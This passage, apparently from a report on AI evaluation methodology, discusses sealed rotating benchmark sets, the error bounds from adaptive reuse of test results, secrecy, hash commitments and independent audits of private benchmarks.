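The simplest way to keep difficulty constant is to write many tasks at once, divide them at random into several sealed sets and open one each quarter. The sets would differ in difficulty only by chance. But a set that is hard for models today soon becomes too easy. At the current pace of progress, and with the steepness of METR's curve, a score of 50% rises to about 92% in 15 months. The original stock would therefore need to include many tasks that no model can yet do, and those are the most expensive to write.

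### What to tell developers

If evaluators use a sealed test set only once, they can publish exact scores. They would announce a date, have each company submit one finished model, and test all the models together. Nobody could use the results to choose another model for the same set, so the scores would be about as reliable as those of any models chosen in advance.

A company that releases a major model between these dates needs a result sooner. Evaluators may then have to use the same set for several scores, and they have to limit what each score reveals. The following table applies the counting argument behind the (n + 1)^k bound to ten successive tests on a set of 1,570 questions. It shows how far any score could be from the true one, with 95% confidence, if the developer used all the earlier results to choose each new model.

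| What the developer learns after each test | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Whether the model passed a fixed level | 6.0 points |
| The record, in five-point steps, when a model beats it | 8.2 points |
| The score, rounded to the nearest five points | 10.4 points |
| The exact score | 15.7 points |

For comparison, the figure for a single model chosen in advance is 3.4 points. All the figures roughly double with 400 questions instead of 1,570. They are worst cases, and ordinary developers would probably cause much smaller errors, but the options should still rank in the same order.

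Evaluators should also avoid publishing separate scores for each type of task while a test set is in use, because task-level scores roughly doubled the false wins in Allouah and Duchi's attacks.

Pass-or-fail results protect the questions best, but forecasters need exact scores to fit a trend. Evaluators can release those scores when they retire the test set. Under a quarterly schedule, forecasters would wait up to three months for the scores and could use the pass-or-fail results as warnings in the meantime.

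Developers can use a retired set to improve their models, since nobody will rely on it as a fresh test. It also becomes the exposed set for the next comparison of public and fresh tests. Evaluators have to keep secret any tasks they plan to carry over, and should leave them out of the reported scores. Developers will still learn what kinds of tasks to expect, so this schedule doesn't prevent them from training for the test.

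Existing benchmarks follow parts of this plan. Half of MCP-Atlas is private, but its developers reuse that half. Liang and colleagues plan a new test about every six months. They use each test once, then publish it and mark it as expired. However, the questions differ too much from those in public benchmarks to measure inflation.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Evaluators can withhold the answer key, but the developer could store the questions and the model's answers. METR uses only providers that agree to keep no copy, but outsiders can't easily verify such promises. Using each set only briefly limits the damage, because evaluators will have retired most of the questions by the time a developer has trained a new model on them. The tasks carried over between rounds remain at risk, so evaluators should replace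 some of them in every round. Agents that can search the web may also reveal parts of a question in their searches.

Secrecy can also hide faulty questions. Outside researchers could find the unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because its makers had published many of its tasks. A permanently secret test could have just as many errors without anyone outside knowing. Liang and colleagues similarly object that nobody else can reproduce the results of private benchmarks, so they publish their questions after use.

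Publishing a question set after retiring it would let outsiders find mistakes within a few months, but a company might already have acted on the results by then. An independent auditor could therefore check a sample of the questions before the first test. The evaluators could also publish a cryptographic hash of the whole set when they seal it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file would change the code. Outsiders could later use it to confirm that nobody had replaced inconvenient questions after seeing the scores.

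Evaluators can't publish some questions about biological weapons even after retiring them, so outside checks must be private. Anthropic's policy for its risk reports is a possible template. If a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the omissions were reasonable. An auditor of a secret test could likewise publish an error rate without revealing any questions.

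Such audits are useful only if the auditor can publish unwelcome findings. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored zero.
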